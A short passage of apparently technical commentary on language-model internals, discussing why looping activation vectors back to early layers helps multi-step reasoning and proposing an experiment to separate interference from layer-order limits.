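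Looping is more informative because it returns the whole activation vector to the early layers, including any interference. Looping worked in Zhang and colleagues' model, which therefore didn't need to turn the intermediate answer into a clean token. A more direct test would compare feeding back the raw vector with feeding back a version containing only the intermediate answer, using the same number of passes. The cleaned version should do much better if interference is the main obstacle, and about as well as the raw vector if the obstacle is the order of the layers.
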